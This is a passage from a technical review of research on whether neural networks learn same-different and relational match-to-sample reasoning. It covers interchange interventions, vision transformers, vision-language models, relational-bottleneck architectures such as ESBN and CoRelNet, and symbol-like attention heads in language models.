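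A short calculation shows why rotations are harder to fool. Suppose that two groups of inputs are a distance Δ apart along the separating direction, which is at right angles to the steering direction, and do not differ along the steering direction. Swapping a coordinate at an angle θ to the separating direction moves the state along the steering direction by

Δ sin θ cos θ,

which is at most Δ/2. A rotation can therefore create this kind of parasite only if half the gap between the groups is enough to change the output. A general linear map can amplify the gap as much as it needs to. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that parasite features can arise with rotations too, but under stricter conditions. The choice matters in practice, since *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) already uses DAS with general linear maps.

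These experiments did not include hierarchical equality, where a parasite would have to meet a further condition. The same swap has to push the answer towards "negative" when the base's second pair matches and towards "positive" when it is mismatched, so a direction that always pushes towards "negative" is not enough. The steering direction would have to control how the later layers treat the first pair. A map could still link that direction to an unused trace of a = b elsewhere in the layer. Even then, the later layers would contain a mechanism that uses the equality of the first pair, and the only doubt would be where its input comes from.

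Researchers could check for this by running the network on an ordinary input that combines the source's first pair with the base's second pair, such as shoe–flower and hammer–hammer. They could then compare its hidden state with the one the swap produces. If the two states were close, the swap would have put the network into a state it also enters in normal use.

### What a rotation cannot supply

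The main reply to the nonlinear-map objection is that a rotation cannot compare objects, because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. If swaps succeed after a rotation, the network itself must be comparing the objects. Successful swaps would also rule out the circuit with no step for c = d, since recovering that value from the other two takes an XNOR, which a rotation cannot compute.

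Two controls support the reply. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks and found that IIA rose above chance only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers, which gave DAS many random mechanisms to search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that simpler maps reached higher IIAs as training went on. The alignment with a rotation therefore seems to develop as the network learns the task.

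Researchers who allow only rotations may wrongly conclude that a variable is missing, because a network may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude.

Another reply is to test whether the map works on new cases. Sutter, Minder and colleagues did this on a language task where the model reads about two people and must identify which one receives something. A nonlinear map could align even an untrained model perfectly when the same names appeared in training and testing. With new names, the map failed on the untrained model but still worked on the trained one.

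This test is less useful for hierarchical equality. The objects are random vectors, so the swaps used for testing already involved new objects, and a RevNet still scored over 80% on an untrained network. A map that has learned to compare vectors can compare new ones too. A harder test would change the kind of input, for example by training the map on small vectors and testing it on larger ones that the network still classifies correctly.

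The DAS result is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce separate internal variables for the two equalities that nobody built in. However, the result comes from only a few networks, trained on about 100 times as many examples as the earlier two-layer network needed, so a network with less training might work differently.

A network can solve the task without passing this test. For example, a network with a single hidden layer can solve it, but that layer feeds directly into the output sum. The argument about the third layer therefore applies to this layer too, and no rotation can align it with the two equalities on more than 75% of a balanced set of swaps.

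## Relational match-to-sample with images

Except in Tong and Pehlevan's image tests, which covered only simple equality, the networks so far received each object as a separate vector, and two apples always had the same vector. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is instead a single list of 150,528 numbers, compared with 40 for four objects of ten numbers each. Moving an apple slightly changes some of these numbers. Before a network can judge whether a = b, it has to find the objects, work out which colour belongs to which shape, and recognise that two copies with different pixels are the same object.

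### Two pairs in one picture

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch as a vector. In each layer, attention heads pass information between patches, and a head's attention weights determine how much each patch takes from the others. The transformer has more structure than the plain networks in earlier sections, because it applies the same learned weights to every patch and sets its attention by comparing the patches' vectors, but it has no operator for equality.

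Each of the 256 objects had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and two objects counted as "same" only if they matched in both. Each image showed one pair in the top left corner and another pair elsewhere. The network had to judge whether the two pairs had the same relation, so this was the judgement form of the task, although the researchers call it RMTS. They added noise to the colours and shifted the objects at random, so identical objects had different pixel values. But they kept each object within one patch or a block of four, so no patch contained parts of two objects.

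Five of the six transformers had already been trained on other image tasks. CLIP had learned to match images to captions, the ImageNet model to classify photographs, and DINOv2, DINO and MAE had learned from images without labels. The sixth started with random weights. All six then trained on 6,400 images of the relational task. In a second experiment, each shape appeared in only two colours during training, which left 32 of the 256 objects.

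| Pretraining | Images used (millions) | Trained on all 256 objects | Trained on 32: same objects | Trained on 32: new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 98.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 98.2% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | 14.2 | 89.3% | 92.3% | 84.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | 87.7% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 1.28 | 93.4% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| None | 0 | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The scores for all 256 objects are for new images of familiar objects. A network could do well on those by memorising the 256 matching pairs and treating every other pair as different. The last column is harder to explain by memorisation, since a blue triangle could be new even though the network had seen other blue objects and other triangles. The strictest test used new shapes in new colours. A version of CLIP with larger patches scored 90.5% on it after training on all 256 objects, and 86.2% after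 training on 32.

The two models pretrained on more than 100 million images did best, and Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of data matters more than the kind of pretraining. But five models are too few to separate these effects, and MAE beat the ImageNet model on the full set of objects despite being pretrained on less than a tenth as much data. DINOv2 learned without captions, so its score of 98.2% is evidence that a network can judge relations between relations without training in language.

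### A perceptual stage and a relational stage

To see how the transformers did this, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention went from an object's patches to patches outside that object. In CLIP, most heads in the first half of the layers were local, attending within objects, and most heads in the second half were global.

On the relational task, attention within objects peaked in layer 3, counting from 0. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked in layer 5, and attention between the two pairs peaked later. We would expect this order if the network first identified the objects, then worked out whether a = b and c = d, and finally compared the results. The researchers call the local part the perceptual stage and the global part the relational stage.

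Attention patterns show where information goes, but not whether the network uses it correctly. When the researchers tested the networks without further training on simple equality in realistic pictures of objects on a table, DINOv2 again showed the two stages but scored 48%, which is chance, while CLIP scored 93.9%. A network can also do fairly well without distinct stages, as MAE did on the relational task with local and global heads mixed throughout.

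### Changing colours, shapes and relations

The researchers then intervened on the transformers' internal states, first using distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for separate directions for colour and shape. Suppose an image contains a blue square and a red square. Replacing the blue square's colour directions with those of a red object in another image should make the network treat the squares as the same. In CLIP this worked in the early layers and stopped working by layer 5. It also failed when the researchers took the colour from the wrong object in the other image. The early layers therefore seem to store colour and shape separately for each object.

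A second experiment tested whether the comparison works for colours and shapes that no image contains. The researchers inserted invented values into both objects of a pair, using either the same value twice or two different values. On simple equality, CLIP usually responded correctly when the invented values were sums of two real ones, and less often when they were averages. It had limited success with vectors drawn at random to resemble real values, and none with completely random vectors.

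The comparison is thus less general than the one Geiger and colleagues' small networks learned, which worked for new random vectors. Part of the failure may come from the method, because where an object covered four patches, the researchers put the same random vector into all four, whereas the sums kept the natural differences between patches. But this can't be the whole explanation, since results were similar for the version of CLIP with one patch per object.

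In the third experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from a pair's patches whether its objects matched. This gave them one direction for "same" and one for "different". At layer 5 in CLIP, adding the "different" direction to a matching pair reliably made the network answer as if the pair were mismatched, while adding the "same" direction to a matching pair had little effect.

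This is good evidence for intermediate equality in a network that works from pixels. The same direction worked for pairs with different shapes and colours, and a fixed direction cannot itself compare objects. The direction also gives all mismatched pairs something in common, which the reused equality network lacked before hierarchical training. The classifier could still decode the judgement from later layers, but adding the direction there no longer changed the answer, so the network had stopped using that information. The intervention also worked on DINOv2, but much less well on DINO, MAE and the ImageNet model. Those three may solve the task without a common representation of "same" and "different".

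### Learning from scratch

The transformer with random starting weights got only 49.2% of its training images right, so it failed to learn the task. In the simple equality task with all 256 objects, it reached 80.5% accuracy on new images.

Lepori and colleagues tried to fix this with two extra training goals. One rewarded the network for storing shape in one half of each patch's layer 3 vector and colour in the other. The second rewarded it for attending within objects in layers 3 to 5, within pairs in layers 6 and 7, and between pairs in layers 8 and 9. They trained these networks on 32 objects.

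| Extra goal | Training images | New images, same objects | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Attention in stages | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either goal alone greatly improved simple equality, but the relational task needed both. Without the part of the attention goal that rewarded attention within pairs, the networks stayed near 50%. That part required the researchers to specify in the training procedure which patches belonged to which pair. The network therefore learned the comparison but was given the layout of the task, as with the reused equality network.

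The failure does not prove that a transformer needs either pretraining or extra goals. The transformer had only 6,400 training images, while the two-layer network of Geiger and colleagues needed more than 20,000 examples even with clean vectors. The transformer also trained with a very small learning rate, which is better suited to adjusting a pretrained network than to learning from random weights.

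With more data and more informative labels, networks can learn to match relations from images without pretraining. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) trained four networks to classify 400,000 rows of three pictures by the rule each row followed, such as "constant shape". The researchers then showed each network a sample row and two other rows that followed rules absent from training, and took the row whose internal representation was more similar to the sample's as the network's choice.

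All four networks beat chance, including an ordinary vision transformer. The best, a specialised design, had an error rate of 26.8% on a set of trials where people's error rate was 27.0%. The training labels directly identified the relation in each row, much as the chimpanzees' tokens did. In Lepori and colleagues' task, the label indicates only whether two unnamed relations match.

### Unfamiliar kinds of shape

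Pretrained networks do much worse when the test shapes differ more from the training shapes. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (Puebla and Bowers, 2024) trained networks on both forms of the relational task with outlined shapes, then tested them on 13 other kinds, including filled shapes, arrows and rectangles. One network was ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Convolutional networks detect features by applying the same small filters across the whole image.

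| Task | ResNet-50, familiar kind | ResNet-50, 13 new kinds | CLIP, 13 new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple equality | 99.0% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| Judgement form | 99.0% | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Choice form (RMTS) | 93.3% | 62.6% | 70.7% |

CLIP's averages barely fell from simple equality to the two relational tasks, so most of its difficulty seems to come from judging unfamiliar shapes rather than comparing relations. If it had judged each pair correctly 72.7% of the time, independently of the other pair, it would have scored only about 60% on the judgement form. Its higher actual score makes sense if CLIP handles some kinds of shape well and fails on others. Some of the new kinds also required finer distinctions, such as whether the smaller of two touching circles was above or below the larger one.

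Even after training on nine kinds of shape at once, CLIP did poorly on the relational tasks with the other four kinds. These results limit the conclusion of *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), which reports nearly 100% accuracy for CLIP on new stimuli under certain conditions. Puebla and Bowers point out that the earlier tests left out four of the hardest kinds of shape.

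Convolutional networks trained from scratch had often failed even at simple equality. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, repeated this failure with ten kinds of shape and then changed only the training method. In ordinary training, their networks averaged about 50% on new images of the same kinds. In meta-learning, the network receives a small group of images with one kind of shape and takes a practice step on some of them:

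θ′ = θ − α∇L_practice(θ),

where θ is the current set of weights and α is the size of the step. The training procedure then adjusts θ so that the updated weights, θ′, make fewer errors on the other images in the group. A feature that helps only with the practice images earns nothing.

A network with six convolutional layers reached almost perfect accuracy on new images of the ten kinds. When Gupta and colleagues left one kind out of training and tested on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten kinds and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. The network appears to have had four to ten labelled practice images of the new kind before each test, so this test was easier than the one Puebla and Bowers used. Gupta and colleagues did not test relations between relations, but their result makes it less likely that convolutional networks fail the relational tasks because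 they cannot represent sameness.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models accept images and text together and answer in words. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave four of these models 200 trials of the choice form. The correct pair matched the sample in both colour relation and shape relation, for example "different colour, same shape", while the wrong pair matched in only one. The researchers showed the three pairs either in one image or in separate images.

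| Model | One image | Separate images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% |

Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors largely to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping each object's features together when several objects are present. This explanation fits GPT-4v, whose accuracy at listing every object's features also rose from 85% to 100% with separate images, but not Gemini, which listed every feature correctly in both conditions and still matched relations at close to chance. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) later found that vision-language models keep objects' features together by tracking their locations, and traced binding errors to failures of this tracking.

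The strongest recent models almost always match simple patterns by relation, but some smaller ones usually match by object unless they reason step by step. *Matching Object or Relation?*, from October 2026, tested smaller models as well as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all three from the first half of that year. Each trial introduced a made-up word with two sample images, whose objects followed a pattern such as small–large–small. The model then had to choose which of two other images the word described. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects in a different pattern.

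| Model | Relational choices, direct answer | Relational choices, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |

The three largest models did worse when the samples shared only the number of objects, with Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing the relational match 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. Smaller models often improved when each image contained more objects. InternVL3-14B, for instance, went from 10% with two objects to 83% with 20. The pigeons, baboons and young children similarly did better with arrays than with pairs.

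The researchers also found something like the two stages inside several open models. Early layers represented images as similar if they shared objects, and later layers if they shared a relation. In Gemma-4-26B, switching off three attention heads that supported the relational choice reduced how often the model made it, from 100% to 50% in direct answers. The researchers describe a competition between an object circuit and a relational circuit. But the drop to 50% suggests that the model lost its basis for choosing, because the rate should have fallen well below 50% if the object circuit had taken over.

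With step-by-step reasoning, the same damaged model returned to 100%. In its written reasoning on one trial, Claude Opus 4.6 described the pattern the samples shared before choosing. Putting the relation into words may therefore give a model a second way to match it, as labels seem to do for chimpanzees and children.

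## Networks built to separate relations from objects

A middle position between plain networks and those with built-in equality units, such as Weyde and Kopparti's, is that a network needs no equality operator. Its design should instead keep information about relations separate from information about objects, so that what it learns about relations applies to any object. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) built the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) on this principle in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, and tested it on RMTS after training it with as few as five objects.

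### Two streams and a memory

In the ESBN, an encoder turns each picture into a vector, z. A controller, which is an LSTM like the one that learned ABA sequences, produces the answer without ever receiving z. The two parts interact only through a memory with two columns. For each picture, the network adds a row with z in one column and a vector from the controller, called a key, in the other.

Suppose the task is basic equality and the first picture is an apple. The encoder produces a vector for it and the controller writes a key beside it. When the next picture arrives, the network compares its vector z with every stored vector vᵢ by taking the dot product, vᵢ·z, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It then computes

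wᵢ = softmax(vᵢ·z), cᵢ = σ(p(vᵢ·z) + q).

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for better matches. The function σ squeezes each confidence value cᵢ into the range from 0 to 1, and the network learns p and q. If kᵢ is the key in row i and g is a learned gate, the controller receives

g Σᵢ wᵢ(kᵢ, cᵢ).

It gets back a mixture of its earlier keys and a measure of how good the match was, but no information about what either picture looks like.

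When only the apple is in memory, its weight is always 1, so the network retrieves the same key whether the next picture is an apple or a hammer, and only the confidence value differs. This explains why removing the confidence values hurt the ESBN's performance on basic equality and RMTS, but not on two other tasks where finding the best match is enough. In RMTS, the network processes six pictures this way and then takes one more step to use what it retrieved last.

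Webb and colleagues found that the keys the controller wrote for new pictures closely resembled those it had written for different pictures in training. A key therefore seems to stand for a role in the task that any object can fill. The designers supplied the column for the keys, but the controller learned what to write there during training.

### Equality from a dot product

The identity that defeats a single weighted sum, s(a, a) + s(b, b) = s(a, b) + s(b, a), does not hold for a dot product. The left side is larger by

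a·a + b·b − 2(a·b) = |a − b|²,

which is above zero whenever a and b differ. With an apple at (0.4, −0.3) and a hammer at (0.1, 0.5), apple–apple scores 0.25, hammer–hammer 0.26 and apple–hammer −0.11. Matching pairs score higher on average before any training, whatever the objects are.

The rule can fail for individual pairs. A teapot's vector of (0.8, −0.6) points in the same direction as the apple's but is twice as long, so the dot product of the apple and the teapot is 0.5, higher than that of the apple with itself. If all vectors have the same length, an object's dot product with itself is always higher than with any other object.

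The ESBN also depended on temporal context normalisation. In each dimension, this subtracts the average over a group of pictures and divides by their standard deviation. For RMTS, the researchers applied it separately to each pair. Apple and hammer become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), apart from any learned rescaling, because two different numbers always lie equally far above and below their average. Apple–apple and hammer–hammer both become (0, 0) and (0, 0). The normalisation therefore gives all "same" pairs one shared code, which does much of the comparison before the controller or the memory operates. It also gives the network information about which pictures form a pair.

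### Training with five objects

Webb and colleagues used 100 small pictures, each of a different written character. They withheld some from training and tested only on those, except when they withheld none. When they withheld 95, only 480 training problems were possible. They gave the other networks the same kind of encoder and the same normalisation. The relation network applies one small network to every pair of objects and adds up the results. The Neural Turing Machine has an external memory, but its controller receives the objects' vectors directly.

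| Network | 0 withheld | 50 withheld | 85 withheld | 95 withheld | 85 withheld, no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 79.8% | 86.4% |
| Relation network | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 79.6% | 50.2% |
| Neural Turing Machine | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
| LSTM | 100% | 99.8% | 94.9% | 60.7% | 80.9% |

The ESBN's accuracy advantage appears only when training objects are very scarce. With 15 training objects, the transformer and the relation network were almost perfect too. The ESBN also learned faster, reaching nearly perfect training accuracy within 100 to 200 weight updates of 32 problems each, or about 3,200 to 6,400 problems. The plain two-layer network needed more than 20,000 examples of hierarchical equality, though it did not have the benefit of normalisation.

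The last column makes it hard to credit the ESBN's success to its separate streams alone. Without normalisation, the ESBN was at chance with 85 objects withheld, while the transformer scored 86.4%. Webb and colleagues note that some networks might have done better without normalisation with further tuning.

The separation gets clearer support from a task in which the network sees a row of pictures in the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA and completes another row with the same pattern. With 95 objects withheld and no normalisation, the ESBN scored 95.2% and the transformer 38.6%, where chance is 25%. Memory by itself doesn't explain such results. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (Sinha, Webb and Cohen, 2020) reports an earlier test of the ESBN in which the Neural Turing Machine, which searched its memory by content as the ESBN did, improved only marginally on the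 LSTM.

The pictures also made the task easier, because two copies of a character were identical in every pixel. Puebla and Bowers could not get the ESBN to learn basic equality with their outlined shapes, and concluded that it had relied on a shortcut in the original pictures instead of learning abstract rules. They also tested a later network by Webb, Mondal and Cohen that first picks out the objects in an image and then compares them by dot product. On RMTS with 13 new kinds of shape, it averaged 62.5%, about the same as ResNet-50. A dot product is useful only if the encoder gives two views of one shape similar vectors, which seems to be the harder problem with unfamiliar shapes.

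### The relational bottleneck

In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) generalise the idea behind the ESBN. They define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to the later stages of reasoning. In hierarchical equality with four objects of ten numbers each, a plain network receives 40 numbers. A bottleneck that compares every possible pair of objects once would pass on only six scores. These are enough to work out the answer if they distinguish matches from mismatches, and they leave later stages little opportunity to memorise particular objects.

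Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022) reduced the ESBN to this principle in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*. Their network, CoRelNet, has no memory, keys or recurrent controller. It computes the dot product of each object with itself and every other object, applies a softmax to each row of the resulting table, and passes the table to a plain feed-forward network. For the six objects in RMTS, the table has 36 entries.

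CoRelNet generalised better than the ESBN. In a version of RMTS that used triplets instead of pairs, CoRelNet was trained on the patterns AAA, ABA and BAA. It was nearly perfect on test triplets with new objects in the patterns AAB and ABC, so it had learned more than a fixed list of patterns.

Three changes to the network show what it relied on. It still worked when the encoder kept its random starting weights, so it did not need to learn how to represent the objects. It did worse when the later stages also received the objects' vectors, which gave them something to memorise. It also generalised poorly when the researchers replaced a·b with (W₁a)·(W₂b), where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The difference between matching and mismatched pairs then becomes

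(a − b)·M(a − b), with M = W₁ᵀW₂,

which can be negative. Training could restore the original dot product by making W₁ and W₂ equal, but it did not find that solution.

How much the bottleneck helps depends on the task, as these scores on shapes absent from training show:

| Task | CoRelNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern, such as ABB? | 97.7% | 50.3% |
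| Do two objects match in colour, and do they match in shape? | 47.2% | 89.1% |

On the row task, which requires comparing relations, networks with the bottleneck succeeded while those without it performed at chance. The bottleneck reduced performance on the last task, where a single similarity score has to convey two separate relations. CoRelNet also had trouble when it had to ignore the background colour, because a dot product compares everything in the vectors, relevant or not. Training the encoder helped, but often only with a strong penalty that pushed it to discard features.

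### How much the designer supplies

A designer who chooses a dot product builds in all the correspondences between the two objects' numbers, which a plain network has to learn from examples. Weyde and Kopparti's comparison units do the same. The result with the untrained encoder makes it hard to argue that CoRelNet learned to recognise sameness, because the network could recognise exact copies from the start.

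A similarity score falls short of a symbol for "same" because it is a matter of degree, and the network has to learn how to use it. In hierarchical equality, dot products nearly give the truth values of a = b and c = d, but CoRelNet's later layers have to learn to compare those two values. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) describes relational convolutions, an architecture designed to represent relations between relations.

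The ESBN also has a built-in mechanism for variables, since its memory can attach a key to any object and use the object to retrieve the key. Marcus could fairly count it as an implementation of symbol manipulation. Its designers acknowledge that they built in this capacity, and conclude that human-like abstraction requires it. But the ESBN's success cannot show that this capacity is necessary, because plain networks learn hierarchical equality without it. Comparing the ESBN with other networks gives better evidence of how much the built-in structure reduces the data needed.

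### Plain networks on tasks from psychology

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, challenged the need for special architectures more directly. They compared plain feed-forward networks, transformers and networks with a relational bottleneck, using total training computation as the common measure. The objects were points on a plane.

In a version of ordinary match-to-sample, each network saw five points on a circle and had to choose the one closest to a sixth. The bottleneck network computed the dot product of the sixth point with each of the others and passed the five scores to a single output layer, which only had to pick the highest. The bottleneck network learned with the least computation, followed by the plain network and then the transformer. The plain network also still did well when the circle changed size at test, while the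 transformer's accuracy fell quickly.

The other two tasks asked for the odd one out among six points. In the first, five points formed a cluster and the odd one lay away from it, and the ranking was the same. In the second, five points lay on a line and the odd one lay beside it, and the simple bottleneck network failed. Its output layer could only take weighted sums of dot products measured from the centre of the six points. Such sums can pick out the point farthest from the centre, but the odd point was often closer to the centre than the ends of the line were. Adding two layers after the bottleneck solved the problem.

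These results are good evidence against the idea that plain networks are bad at relations in general. However, none of the tasks required matching one relation to another, and the networks trained on an unlimited supply of new examples. Tong and Pehlevan acknowledge that unlimited data favours plain networks, and expect architectures with more built-in structure to do better when data are limited.

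They also tested basic equality with symbols that were absent from training. A plain network needed about 4,096 symbols, half of them for training, to become nearly perfect, whereas the ESBN reached 100% accuracy after training on two. The gap is partly due to how the plain network was trained. In Tong and Pehlevan's later work, a network with no built-in comparison did well in the rich regime after training on only five symbols. It did much worse with two, so the ESBN still has an advantage when training symbols are that few.

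### Symbol-like heads in a language model

Large language models have no separate stream for relations, but Llama3-70B appears to have developed something similar. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the model two complete sequences in the pattern ABA or ABB and asked it to finish a third. The items were random words or parts of words from its vocabulary, and the model was right 95% of the time.

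The researchers propose that three groups of attention heads do this in turn. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" attend from the third item of each example to the earlier item it matches, and record that item's position in the pattern. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use those records to predict whether the missing item is an A or a B. In later layers, "retrieval heads" retrieve the word that fills that role in the unfinished sequence. The first group resembles the specialised transformer in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (Altabaa, Webb and colleagues, 2023), where attention compares the objects but passes on vectors that contain no information about them.

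To test the proposal, Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of heads from one prompt to another. These two prompts illustrate the design:

| Pattern | Examples | Unfinished sequence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | apple hammer apple; shoe flower shoe | bottle bell | bottle |
| ABB | hammer apple apple; flower shoe shoe | bell bottle | bottle |

Both prompts have "apple" and "shoe" at the ends of the examples and "bottle" as the right answer. Copying the symbol abstraction heads' outputs from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt would therefore change nothing if the heads passed on only those words, but if they pass on the role, the model should repeat the second item and answer "bell". The copied outputs did shift the model towards "bell". That answer is wrong for both original prompts, so, as with the interchange interventions on hierarchical equality, it could not simply have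 come from the other input.

Disabling heads gave further support for this mechanism. As Yang and colleagues disabled more of the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled the least relevant heads in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after almost all were off. But the separation was imperfect, because the outputs of the first two groups still carried some information about the particular words, so the researchers describe the mechanism as an approximate form of symbol processing. The interventions used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

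This task is related to RMTS but less demanding in that the model never has to match one "different" relation to another. In a text form of RMTS, the model might have to match "bottle bell" to "shoe flower" instead of "hammer hammer", and so treat two pairs of different words as alike. ABA and ABB differ only in which earlier item the last one repeats. The words were also familiar from training, even if their combinations were new.

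### Varied data or built-in comparison?

Transformers have some relevant structure, since they compare items by dot product and use different vectors to find information and to pass it on. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether this structure is necessary by training networks from scratch on ABA and ABB. Each prompt contained one complete example and one unfinished sequence.

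Researchers first averaged the network's internal state at the third item over many ABA prompts, and separately over many ABB prompts. Adding the difference between the two averages to the state for a new ABA prompt should make the network answer as if the pattern were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this works. A high rate means one direction in the network's internal state controls the choice of pattern, whatever the items are.

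The variety of the training data had a large effect on the flip rate:

| What varied | Less varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different items | 50: 0% | 500: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 items | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

With 100 items and two patterns, the network answered new prompts correctly even though its flip rate was only 5%, so it must have used another method. In another experiment, every item appeared only as an A or only as a B during training, so the network could learn each item's role without comparing items. It did well on ordinary tests, but its flip rate was near zero. When the researchers reversed the roles at test, networks trained this way on 100 items failed, while those trained on a much larger vocabulary still succeeded.

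Removing the transformer's special features made much less difference. The flip rate stayed at 100% when the network used the same vectors to find information and to pass it on, and averaged about 90% when a small learned network replaced the dot product. A plain feed-forward network, which has no attention, also reached 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, twice as many as the transformer. This result substantially qualifies Webb's own earlier argument for building in variable-binding.

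The evidence for a symbolic mechanism is weaker in the plain network than in the transformer. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed only the state at the third item, so the change could affect the answer only through later layers. The plain network has no separate state for each item, so they changed its whole hidden state at every layer, including the last ones. A direction that selects which item to output could produce the same flips in the answer, regardless of how the network compared the items. Li and Webb leave open how the plain network implements the rule.
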